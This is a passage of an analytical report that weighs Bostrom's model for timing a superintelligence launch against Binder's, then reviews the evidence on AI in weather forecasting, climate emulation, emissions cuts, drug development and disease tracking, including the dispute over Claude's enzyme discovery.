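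The model puts the launch too early, even by its own standards, because it gives everybody the same 2.5% risk of dying each year. Among some eight billion people, that would mean about 200 million deaths a year. The actual number is about 62 million (170,000 a day), or 0.8%, because most people alive today are not yet old. A short delay would therefore mean far fewer deaths than the model implies. With a death rate of 0.8%, and a risk from AI that falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when that risk reaches roughly 6%, instead of 19%. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, but for decisions about the next few years the difference is large.

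### Objections to Bostrom's argument

The most obvious objection is that people care about more than their own lifespans. The mathematician Olle Häggström makes it forcefully in *Full speed ahead!*. He finds it strange that Bostrom, whose earlier work did so much to draw attention to the far future, should leave out everyone not yet born. He accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, which means making a bold claim, here that we should hurry, and retreating when challenged to the modest claim that this only follows from one ethical view.

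Bostrom says that he is leaving future generations for later work, and that his results don't by themselves support any policy. In online discussion of the paper, he added that the person-affecting view may be part of the truth, though he doesn't think it is all of it. He also argued that governments behave more as if they were serving their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. That is true, but it is weak support for the person-affecting view, because a voter can care less about people in the year 2500 than about her own children and still think it matters a great deal whether anyone is alive then.

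Even a little concern for the future can justify a much longer wait. Suppose a launch today would carry a 50% risk, and the risk falls by 10% a year. In Bostrom's model, people who want only to maximise their own life expectancy should wait about nine years, until the risk is 19%. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy for later generations, they could wait nearly 20 years and launch at a risk of about 6%.

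Another objection is that a heart patient chooses the operation, but most of humanity would have no say in the launch of a superintelligence. Haggstrom thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He doubts that they would give it, because he suspects most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom's reply that he isn't recommending a policy seems weak here, because comparing humanity to a patient raises the question of who can consent on its behalf.

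The risks and benefits would also fall unevenly. A sick 80-year-old has little to lose from an early launch, while a healthy 20-year-old could wait decades for a safer one. Bostrom accepts this and argues that it strengthens the case for speed, because the old, the sick and the poor are worse off and so deserve extra weight. One objection is that people who reach 70 have already had a full life, which would favour the young and a much later launch. He replies that people say this because old age is usually unpleasant now, which superintelligence might change. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

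But his model averages lifespans over everyone. In a footnote, he says that the risk *x* could stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 97% of people (nearly eight billion) would be worth it if the remaining 3% (about 240 million) lived for 1,400 years. Most people would call that an atrocity, even though the average lifespan goes up. The model also assumes that every survivor benefits and that nothing worse than death can happen. Neither assumption would hold if a small group used superintelligence to enslave everyone else.

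Finally, narrower AI might supply much of the benefit without the risk of building superintelligence. If ordinary medical AI could slow ageing, people could wait longer for a safer superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that if everyone expected the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years' time, because most people would live to see it.

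His formula shows how much this matters. If other medicine doubled the average person's remaining life to 80 years, and the risk from AI fell by 10% a year, the best time to launch would be when that risk reached 10%, instead of 19%. If medicine extended remaining life to 400 years, the risk would have to fall below 2%. Bostrom doubts that such medicine would arrive soon, because new treatments have to go through long trials and then reach billions of people. His doubt is reasonable, but cures invented by a superintelligence would face many of the same delays, and his model assumes that death rates fall on the day of the launch.

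### Why the two models disagree

The two models look very different but work in almost the same way. Replacing the background risk in Binder's formula with Bostrom's 2.5% yearly risk of death, with *k* at 10%, gives 0.025/(0.1 + 0.025), or 20%. Bostrom's own formula gives 19%. Nearly all the disagreement comes from what each counts as the danger of waiting.

Binder treats human extinction as the danger, so deaths from old age make no difference as long as other people take the place of those who die. Bostrom counts each of those deaths in full, but considers extinction no worse than the deaths of everyone alive at the time.

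Two people could therefore agree completely about AI and still disagree about whether to launch it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) puts the typical median forecast of human extinction from AI at around 5%. If that risk falls by a tenth each year, 5% is well below Bostrom's 19% threshold, so he would launch at once. At the same rate of decline, someone whose goal was humanity's survival would wait about 20 years, because 5% is about seven times the 0.7% threshold that Binder's formula gives for all of Ord's dangers apart from AI.

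Climate change has little effect on the answer in either model. In Binder's model, it is too unlikely to end humanity to matter much. In Bostrom's, the harm from waiting comes mostly from ageing and disease, so a drug that stopped ageing would weaken his case for hurrying far more than a complete solution to climate change would.

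## What has AI done for climate change so far?

AI has made weather forecasts much better. This helps people live with a changing climate, since a town with five days' warning of a hurricane can evacuate, but it doesn't stop the climate from changing. To do that, AI would have to cut emissions, and the best-known estimates of how much it could cut them are projections for 2035.

### How a learned weather model works

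A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. A learned model usually has no such equations. Its developers train a neural network on ERA5, a detailed reconstruction of past weather, typically from 1979 onwards. The network is given the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state six or twelve hours later. Training adjusts its parameters to reduce its errors. To forecast ten days ahead, the network uses each prediction as the starting point for the next.

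AI weather models take a lot of computing to train but very little to run. *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* (Jacobs) reports that the American weather agency's new AI model produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, with 0.3% of the computing its physics-based model needs. A poor country that can't afford a supercomputer could run a model like that.

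AI weather models still depend on physics, however. ERA5 comes from a physical model that scientists corrected with observations. Most AI forecasts also start from a physics-based system's estimate of today's weather, which combines new observations with the system's previous forecast. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose physics-based model is the usual benchmark, is trying to remove this dependence. Its paper *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a system that forecasts directly from observations. But for now, a weather service that scrapped its physics-based model to save money would lose much of what its AI model depends on.

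### How good are the forecasts?

AI weather models are very good at predicting where hurricanes will go. Jacobs (2025), in *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*, gives preliminary figures for 13 Atlantic storms. Google DeepMind's five-day forecasts misplaced the storms by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main American physics-based model. The comparison left out the ECMWF model, a stronger competitor than the American one.

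In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that show a range of possible outcomes. Google's FGN model forecast a storm's position better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they scored from 2025.

Google's models also do well on temperature. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts over land for all of 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 (another name for FGN) had an error score 25% lower than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. In September 2026, Google introduced a successor, WeatherNext 3, which has reportedly beaten American and European systems on temperature, wind speed and humidity (dpa-AFX, *Google Unveils WeatherNext 3 AI Model For More Accurate Weather Forecasts*,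 2026).

AI forecasts are not better than physics-based ones for every weather variable. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) found that ECMWF's physics-based ensemble predicted wind speed ten metres above the ground, which matters a lot to wind farms, substantially better than its AI ensemble at every forecast length. ECMWF upgraded both systems in May 2026, so the gap may have changed since.

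Combining AI and physics-based forecasting may work better than using either alone. In *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026), researchers used an AI forecast to guide the large-scale weather patterns in ECMWF's physics-based model, which still calculated the local detail. The hybrid scored better than the physics-based model alone on most measures. In a storm over western Scotland, it also came closest to the actual winds near the ground, which the AI forecast underestimated.

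### Record-breaking weather

Average scores say little about the days that matter most, because extreme weather is rare. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, therefore tested models only on records. For each location and calendar month, they took the most extreme values between 1979 and 2017, the years that the AI models had trained on, and then looked for readings in 2018 and 2020 that went beyond them. The year 2020 alone gave them 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. (A single heatwave can set many records, because it covers many locations and times of day.)

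Most of the AI models forecast ordinary weather more accurately than ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model, but the physics-based model beat all of them on record-breaking weather at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records. They also underestimated temperatures during record heat, and the error grew almost in proportion to how far the temperature exceeded the previous record. Their forecasts looked as if each place had a soft upper limit near the hottest temperature in its training data.

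The AI models also tended to go wrong on the same events, perhaps because they were trained on the same data. Agreement among three AI models therefore gives a forecaster less reason for confidence than it would if their errors were independent.

Wessel and colleagues argue that this test was unfair to AI. Zhang and colleagues tested deterministic models, which give a single forecast and are trained to minimise the average squared error. Suppose there is a 25% chance that tomorrow will reach a record 40°C and a 75% chance that it will reach only 32°C. The forecast that minimises the expected squared error is the average, 34°C. A network trained this way would almost never predict the record, even if it had learned the odds perfectly. ECMWF's high-resolution model instead simulates one possible course of the weather, so its forecasts can be as extreme as real weather.

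So Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles and got the opposite result. The table shows how the ensembles predicted record heat in 2022. In the last column, a perfect system would score 1, and a score above 1 means the system predicted too few records.

| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Records that occurred, relative to the number forecast |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics-based, raw | 39–45% | 1.48 |
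| ECMWF physics-based, statistically corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% | 0.97 |

Weather services usually correct their raw forecasts before issuing them, so the second row is the fairer comparison. After correction, the AI models no longer have the advantage of missing fewer records, but this is partly because the corrected forecasts predict too many records.

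Wessel and colleagues are right that the earlier result doesn't apply to AI weather models in general. But that result still matters to anyone using a deterministic AI forecast, and the Wessel test covers only heat in one year. Wind is harder to predict than heat. Chalumeau and colleagues studied versions of the same two AI models and found that both predicted hurricane winds that were too weak, although they located the strongest winds better than ECMWF's ensemble did. Evacuation orders depend on both the strength and the location of the winds. Zhang and colleagues told Physics World that they are now testing probabilistic AI models too.

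### Storms stronger than any in training

The heat records were often only slightly outside the range of the models' training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, set a harder test. They trained versions of an AI model called FourCastNet on different data and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms, the strongest class. They trained one version on all the data from 1979 to 2015. For another, they removed every sample in which air pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower pressure, so this removed roughly all storms of Category 3 and above. For a third, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms.

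The version trained without strong tropical storms couldn't predict them. The real storms had pressures below 970 hectopascals, but its forecasts barely went below 980. When the forecast started with a storm already stronger than any in the training data, the model predicted that the storm would weaken. The version trained on data with random gaps did about as well as the one trained on all the data, so having less data wasn't the cause.

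This kind of failure is easy to miss because all three versions were about equally good at forecasting ordinary weather. A weather service that checked only the usual scores would not have known that one of them would predict a moderate hurricane when a devastating one was coming.

The researchers also removed strong storms in only one ocean basin, such as the North Atlantic, from the training data. Those versions did much better, which suggests that a model can apply what it learns about typhoons in the Pacific to hurricanes in the Atlantic. An AI model may therefore cope with a storm unprecedented in one place if something similar has happened elsewhere. A storm unprecedented everywhere is more worrying, and climate change makes that more likely. FourCastNet is older than FGN, and nobody has published the same experiment on FGN, so it isn't clear how much the newer training methods help.

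### Predicting a warmer climate

Forecasters can check a weather forecast the next day, but they have to wait until 2070 to check a climate projection for that year. A climate model therefore can't build up the kind of track record that makes a weather model trustworthy.

Benestad (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and downscaling global climate model future projections*, explains why AI's success with weather may not carry over to downscaling, which means working out local conditions from a global model's coarse projection. An AI learns how local rainfall has depended on large-scale conditions, but warming may change that relationship. He compares this to training a model on winter rainfall and using it in summer. Tests on recent weather can't reveal the problem because the relationship hasn't changed much yet.

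Benestad's paper is a critical review rather than a new experiment, and he says in a RealClimate blog post, *AI/ML climate magic?*, that he has helped develop the statistical methods he prefers. But *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison of AI climate models, supports his worry. The researchers gave several models the observed sea temperatures from 1979 to 2024 and had them simulate the atmosphere. The AI models reproduced the past climate as well as a conventional model did, though some underestimated the warming trend. Their predictions diverged when the researchers gave them conditions outside the historical range.

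In one of those tests, researchers made the sea 2°C or 4°C warmer everywhere. They had to add the warming themselves because the models leave out the direct effect of carbon dioxide. According to *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026), the developers left it out because they feared the models would overfit, or learn accidental patterns in the data. Carbon dioxide and temperature have both risen since 1979, so a network could easily learn a false connection between carbon dioxide and anything else that changed over those decades. Governments therefore can't use these models to estimate how much the world will warm if emissions double.

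Another approach is to train an AI on simulations of the future instead of records of the past. Such a system is an emulator, a cheap imitation of a physics-based climate model. Emulators are useful because simulating a single emissions pathway can take weeks on a supercomputer and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. But an emulator doesn't need to be a deep neural network. Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators*, compared several with a much simpler method, which works in two steps:

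global warming = *a* × total CO₂ emitted + *b*

local change = *c* × global warming + *d*

Each place has its own *c* and *d*. For example, if a town warms by 1.5°C for each degree of global warming, the method predicts that it will be 3°C warmer when the world is 2°C warmer. The method needs about 28,000 parameters to cover the globe, while ClimaX, the leading deep learning emulator, has 108 million. The table shows the errors of both in predicting the local pattern of climate for 2080 to 2100, measured against a physics-based model (lower is better).

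| | Simple linear method | ClimaX |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.079 | 0.085 |
| Rainfall | 1.87 | 2.19 |
| Heavy rainfall | 2.25 | 2.68 |
| Difference between day and night temperatures | 8.02 | 6.69 |

The simple method was more accurate on three of the four variables, including rainfall, where scientists had expected a neural network to do better. The reason seems to be that the training data averaged only three simulations of each pathway. With so few, a neural network can fit random wet and dry decades as if emissions had caused them, while a straight line is too simple to do so. When the researchers used 50 simulations from another climate model, a neural network did slightly better on rainfall, but the simple method was still more accurate on temperature. So deep learning can help with emulation, but somebody first has to run many physics-based simulations, and the emulator will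 reproduce any errors in them.

### How much could AI cut emissions?

In the best-known estimate, *Green and Intelligent* (2025), the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues argued that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, roughly a twentieth to a tenth of what the world emits now. They looked at three sectors. AI would save about 1.8 billion tonnes in electricity, by getting more out of wind and solar power, and 0.5 to 0.6 billion in cars. The remaining 0.9 to 3.0 billion would come from people replacing meat and dairy with alternative proteins, which AI would help make cheaper and tastier.

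Almost all of the difference between the low and high estimates therefore depends on what people choose to eat. An AI might well find a better recipe for a plant-based burger, but it is much harder to predict how many people would then give up beef.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Energy and AI* (2025), gave a lower figure of about 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035. It looked at energy use and existing AI applications, such as systems that run factories and buildings more efficiently, and assumed they would be widely adopted. The figure is therefore not a forecast, and the IEA warned that nothing currently ensures such wide adoption.

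*The AI Climate Hoax*, a 2026 report Joshi wrote with civil society groups, is much more critical of such claims. Joshi collected the most prominent claims that AI benefits the climate and classified each by the kind of AI and the evidence cited. Only 26% cited published academic research, and 36% cited nothing. Most concerned "traditional" AI, such as prediction and control systems, rather than the energy-intensive generative AI behind chatbots. Joshi accuses technology companies of using the benefits of traditional AI to excuse the emissions of generative AI.

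These percentages describe how companies and others argue in public, not how much AI saves. A claim without a citation can still be true, and prominent claims may be worse supported than the rest. Joshi's distinction between kinds of AI is more important. A prediction system that helps a wind farm sell more electricity doesn't justify building a data centre for chatbots. The labels are imperfect, though. WeatherGen uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators, but needs little computing power. A system's energy use depends more on its size and how often people use it than on whether it is labelled generative.

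Joshi also says that any savings are "dwarfed" by the growth in generative AI's energy use. The IEA's numbers don't support this if AI applications spread as widely as it assumes, because the projected savings of 1.4 billion tonnes are several times what it expects data centres to emit. However, those savings are still hypothetical, while data centres are already running.

### What AI itself uses

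The IEA estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and projects that they will use about 945 by 2030. It puts the emissions from generating that electricity at about 180 million tonnes a year, and expects them to reach around 300 million by 2035, or 500 million if AI grows very quickly. These figures cover all data centre use, including email and film streaming, so AI's share is smaller.

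*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a McKinsey projection that data centres' demand for power will rise from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 in 2030, when AI could account for around 70% of data centre capacity. Google's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, even though the company had made its operations more efficient and bought more renewable energy.

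Companies can measure their electricity use much more easily than the effects of AI on everyone else. One of these effects is rebound, where efficiency makes something cheaper and people use more of it. AI also helps companies extract oil and gas, which is left out of estimates that cover only the helpful uses. Galaz and colleagues, who are optimistic about AI in research, describe AI's net effect on emissions as contested. The favourable analyses they cite assume supportive climate policies, which governments have often failed to adopt.

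### From a claimed saving to a net one

Suppose a company sells an AI system that controls heating and cooling in offices. In a trial, the system cut one building's emissions by 10%. The country's offices emit 100 million tonnes a year, so the company announces that its system could save 10 million tonnes. These numbers are invented to show how to work out the real effect from such an announcement.

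| Step | Assumption | Saving left (million tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | Every office saves 10% | 10 |
| Adoption | Only 40% of offices install the system | 4 |
| What would have happened anyway | A quarter of the saving would have come from ordinary timers and thermostats | 3 |
| Rebound | Cheaper heating leads staff to keep rooms warmer, which loses a fifth of the saving | 2.4 |
| AI's own energy | Running the system emits 0.1 million tonnes | 2.3 |

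As a formula, the net saving is

N = C × a × (1 − b) × (1 − r) − E,

where *C* is the claimed saving, *a* the share of offices that adopt the system, *b* the share of the saving that would have happened anyway, *r* the share lost to rebound, and *E* the emissions from running the AI.

The net saving is less than a quarter of the claimed saving, mostly because of offices that never install the system. The AI's own energy use accounts for very little of the difference. If the company instead used a large language model that emitted 1 million tonnes, the net saving would fall to 1.4 million tonnes. If the model emitted more than 2.4 million tonnes, the system would cause more emissions than it prevented.

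The same fairly ordinary assumptions about adoption and rebound would shrink the IEA's 1.4 billion tonnes to about 0.34 billion, barely more than the 0.3 billion it expects data centres to emit in 2035. AI's net effect need not be close to zero, though, because data centres also do much work unrelated to AI, and some uses of AI will spread faster than this one.

The company could replace some of the guesses with measurements by installing the system in a randomly chosen half of its customers' offices and comparing their energy bills with the other half's a year later. The difference would show how much the AI saved beyond what those offices would have saved anyway, after any rebound inside the building. It wouldn't account for how the owners spent the savings, for example on flights.

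## What has AI done against disease so far?

Claims about new drugs are easier to check than claims about emissions, because regulators require drug companies to run randomised tests, which were optional for the office heating company. AI has clearly shortened the search for new drugs, but there is much less evidence that the drugs it helps find are more likely to work. As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

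### From target to approval

Drug developers usually start with a target, often a protein involved in the disease. Chemists then look for a molecule that acts on the target and improve it until they have a "preclinical candidate", a version worth formally testing for safety in animals. If it passes, trials in people can begin.

| Step | Usual time | What AI has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing a molecule | 3–5 years | About 18 months for one prominent drug |
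| Safety tests in animals | A year or more | Little so far |
| Phase 1: safety and dose, in 20–100 people | Several months | More drugs may be passing |
| Phase 2: first signs of benefit, in up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | No clear change |
| Phase 3: proof of benefit, in 300–3,000 patients | 1–4 years | No clear change |
| Review by the regulator | Six months to a year | Little so far |

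The times for the three trial phases come from the FDA, as reported by AIAIAI.FYI, and the figures for the first step come from *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*.

AlphaFold helps with the first step. Working out a protein's structure in a laboratory can take months or years, while AlphaFold predicts it from the protein's sequence. It does this well because it learned from a specialised dataset that scientists had built over decades, as Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* points out, but much of biology has no such dataset.

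Newer systems also design proteins. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that two of the company's models designed proteins to bind to 15 targets, and that more than 20% of the designs worked. The success rate ranged from 90% for some targets to zero for others. Researchers had already studied most of the targets extensively, and a protein that binds to its target in a dish still needs much more development and testing before it could become a medicine.

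### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the best test so far of AI-led drug design, because its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. Insilico used AI to pick the protein TNIK, which helps activate the cells that make scar tissue, and then to generate molecules that fit a pocket in the protein. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took roughly 18 months to get from the target to a preclinical candidate. In a phase 1 trial, 78 healthy volunteers tolerated the drug well.

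The phase 2a trial, a small, early type of phase 2 trial, enrolled 71 patients in China. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, researchers randomly assigned the patients to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, on top of their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects, which the review calls rare, included liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium.

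The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that it rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres (mL) in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 mL in those on the placebo. A change of about 80 mL is enough to matter to a patient.

But each group had only about 18 people. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), who published the trial in Nature Medicine as *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, give a 95% confidence interval of 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the highest dose and −116.1 to 75.6 mL for the placebo. These intervals allow a rough calculation of the uncertainty in the difference between the groups:

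119 ± √(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 119 ± 130 mL

The true benefit could therefore plausibly be very large or zero. The highest dose was also the best of three, and the best of several small groups tends to look better than it is. Twelve weeks is a short time in a disease that progresses over years. The result justifies a larger trial, but it can't show that the drug works.

Insilico has now started that trial. According to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026), 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites will take rentosertib or a placebo for a year, and the trial should finish at the end of 2029.

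### Other drugs in late-stage trials

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is much closer to approval. Takeda, its Japanese owner, has submitted results from nearly 3,000 patients, and the FDA is due to decide in the first quarter of 2027. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that in two phase 3 trials, 61% and 52% of patients on zasocitinib had at least a 90% improvement after 16 weeks, compared with 5% and 4% on a placebo. Zasocitinib has also outperformed a rival pill, Sotyktu, in a direct comparison.

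Zasocitinib almost certainly works, but it is less clear how much AI contributed. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes the drug as designed with AI. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and Sotyktu already acts on the same target. Zasocitinib is therefore stronger evidence than rentosertib that a drug designed with AI can help patients, but a successful phase 3 trial of rentosertib would be better evidence of AI's contribution.

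Other AI drugs have failed, and the record is still short. City News Service cites a 2024 analysis in which 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed phase 1, well above the industry average, but only 40% passed phase 2, about the same as other drugs. These results would make sense if AI were good at designing safe molecules but no better than people at choosing targets that matter to the disease.

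PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a more favourable comparison, in which 45% of drugs from AI-focused companies got through phase 2, against 29% across the industry. The two sources give similar success rates for AI drugs and differ mainly on the rate for other drugs. Both rely on limited data. If four out of ten drugs succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Even Insilico's co-chief executive, Ren Feng, says that AI drugs haven't yet shown a higher success rate, because too few have completed late-stage trials.

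### Why a faster search isn't a much faster cure

Completing the first step in 18 months instead of three to five years saves one and a half to three and a half years. But Rentosertib's phase 3 trial alone will take more than three years, and delays like this make Amodei's forecast for medicine harder to achieve.

Failure is an even bigger problem than slowness. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reports that drug companies spend about $140 billion a year on human trials, while regulators approve only about 12% of drug candidates. Suppose AI could identify half of the failures in advance without rejecting any drug that works. Of every 100 candidates, 56 would go into trials and the same 12 would succeed, which would raise the success rate from 12% to 21% and free up money and patients for other trials.

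Some companies are trying to predict the results of clinical trials by simulating them on virtual patients. BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, gave Reuters its predictions for several trials before the results came out, and got five of the first six right. That is promising, but coin tosses would do at least as well about 11% of the time. The chemist Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate, told an audience in Shanghai that "we don't have good computer models for patients", though good ones exist for atoms and proteins.

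A drug that works still has to reach people. In January 2020, Moderna took two days to settle on the genetic sequence of its COVID-19 vaccine, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December. A perfect AI designer could have shortened this by at most two days. Factories then had to make billions of doses, and richer countries bought most of the early supply. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

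### The disputed enzyme discovery

AI companies also claim that their systems can make basic biological discoveries, which might eventually lead to new kinds of treatment. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* credited the company's Claude model with making the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

Scientists told about 950 Claude agents, which can plan and carry out tasks, to search DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases. These are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that the agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and narrowed about 3,500 candidates down to 20. One agent noticed a series of repeated DNA sequences beside the gene for one of the enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. Similar repeats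 in bacteria led biologists to discover CRISPR.

In Anthropic's technical report *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write that transcripts show Claude spotting the tandem repeats by reading the DNA directly. They named the reverse transcriptase system ART. Its function is still unknown, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work.

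Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Irish Times, gives his account. He came across the enzymes in 2022, and a company he advised included them in a patent filing the next year. His group hadn't published its findings, but the group had used Claude for years and had given it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material.

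Anthropic replied that it didn't train Claude on users' transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. It accepts that scientists already knew of the enzyme, but considers the array of repeats and a partner protein new. Mestre says his group had identified both more than a year earlier.

Mestre has a good case that his group made the discovery first. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said he and others had been discussing these systems with Mestre for years, and The New York Times reviewed messages and figures that document Mestre's work. There is much less evidence that Claude learned of the work from him. According to Scripps News, Mestre told CNN that he couldn't show that Anthropic had taken his work. He now thinks it more plausible that Anthropic's scientists gave the search more guidance than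 the word "autonomous" suggests.

The agents were given five example enzymes to start from, and four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists, according to Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin. Publishing the exact prompts and full transcripts would help outsiders judge how much guidance Claude had. If Claude found the repeats independently, that would still be impressive, even though Mestre had seen them first.

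Either way, the finding is a very early step towards a treatment. Regulators didn't approve the first medicine based on CRISPR until 2023, decades after biologists had noticed its repeats. The dispute may also make researchers less willing to use AI. Finkelstein expects many to hesitate before entering unpublished results, and Mestre is moving his projects off Claude.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, is the best-known case of trusting a disease-tracking system too early. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but its figures arrive one to two weeks late. Google hoped to estimate the same share within about a day from people's searches.

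Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) explain the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*. They took 50 million common searches and tested how well each one alone matched past CDC figures. They then combined the best 45 and fitted the equation

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q),

where *P* is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, *Q* is the share of searches that used one of the 45 terms, and logit(*x*) = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). On data they had held back for testing, the estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

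Google Flu Trends did not stay accurate. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found that it had overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in the 2012–13 season, it predicted more than twice the actual share of doctor visits for flu-like illness.

One weakness was that Google had compared 50 million searches with only 1,152 data points. If one unrelated search in a million rose and fell with flu, there would be 50 false matches. Google's researchers had to remove searches about high school basketball, which people also look up in winter. News coverage may have added to the errors, since frightening headlines lead healthy people to search for flu symptoms, but Lazer and colleagues doubted that this could explain two years of wrong estimates.

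"The Parable of Google Flu" puts more weight on changes Google made to its search engine. Google began suggesting related searches and, from early 2012, showed possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as "fever". This probably increased searches about flu without any increase in illness. The equation depended on the relationship between searches and illness staying the same.

A much simpler method, projecting the CDC's old figures forward, had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google's system. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the searches did contain useful information, but it was a mistake to treat them as a replacement for the CDC's reports. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

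### COVID-19 prediction and imaging

In 2020, researchers rushed to build models to diagnose COVID-19 or predict which patients would become seriously ill. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues reviewed these models in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (2020) and kept updating the review. By early 2021, they had assessed 232 models and considered only two promising enough for further testing.

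A common flaw was leaving out patients whose outcome was still unknown. Suppose that when a study ends, 10 of 100 patients have died, 30 have gone home and 60 are still in hospital. A model trained on the 40 known outcomes would predict a death rate of 25%. If 5 of the other 60 die later, the true rate is 15%.

Models that read chest scans did no better. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) screened 2,212 studies for *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*, examined 62 in detail and found none ready for clinical use. Several used scans of children aged one to five as examples without COVID-19 and scans of adults as examples with it. A model could score very well on such data by distinguishing children from adults.

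These failures came more from poor data and weak tests than from any permanent limit of AI. Researchers in Sweden tested AI in breast cancer screening in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the MASAI trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that screening with AI found 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

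### How good is outbreak forecasting now?

Forecasters now usually combine many models and publish a range of outcomes. In the CDC's FluSight project, teams predict flu hospital admissions up to four weeks ahead. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) compared their forecasts with a baseline in which admissions stay near the last week's level. Only 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season, and 12 of 18 did in the second. The combined forecast ranked second in the first season and fifth in the next. It was less reliable when admissions were changing quickly, which is when hospitals most need it.

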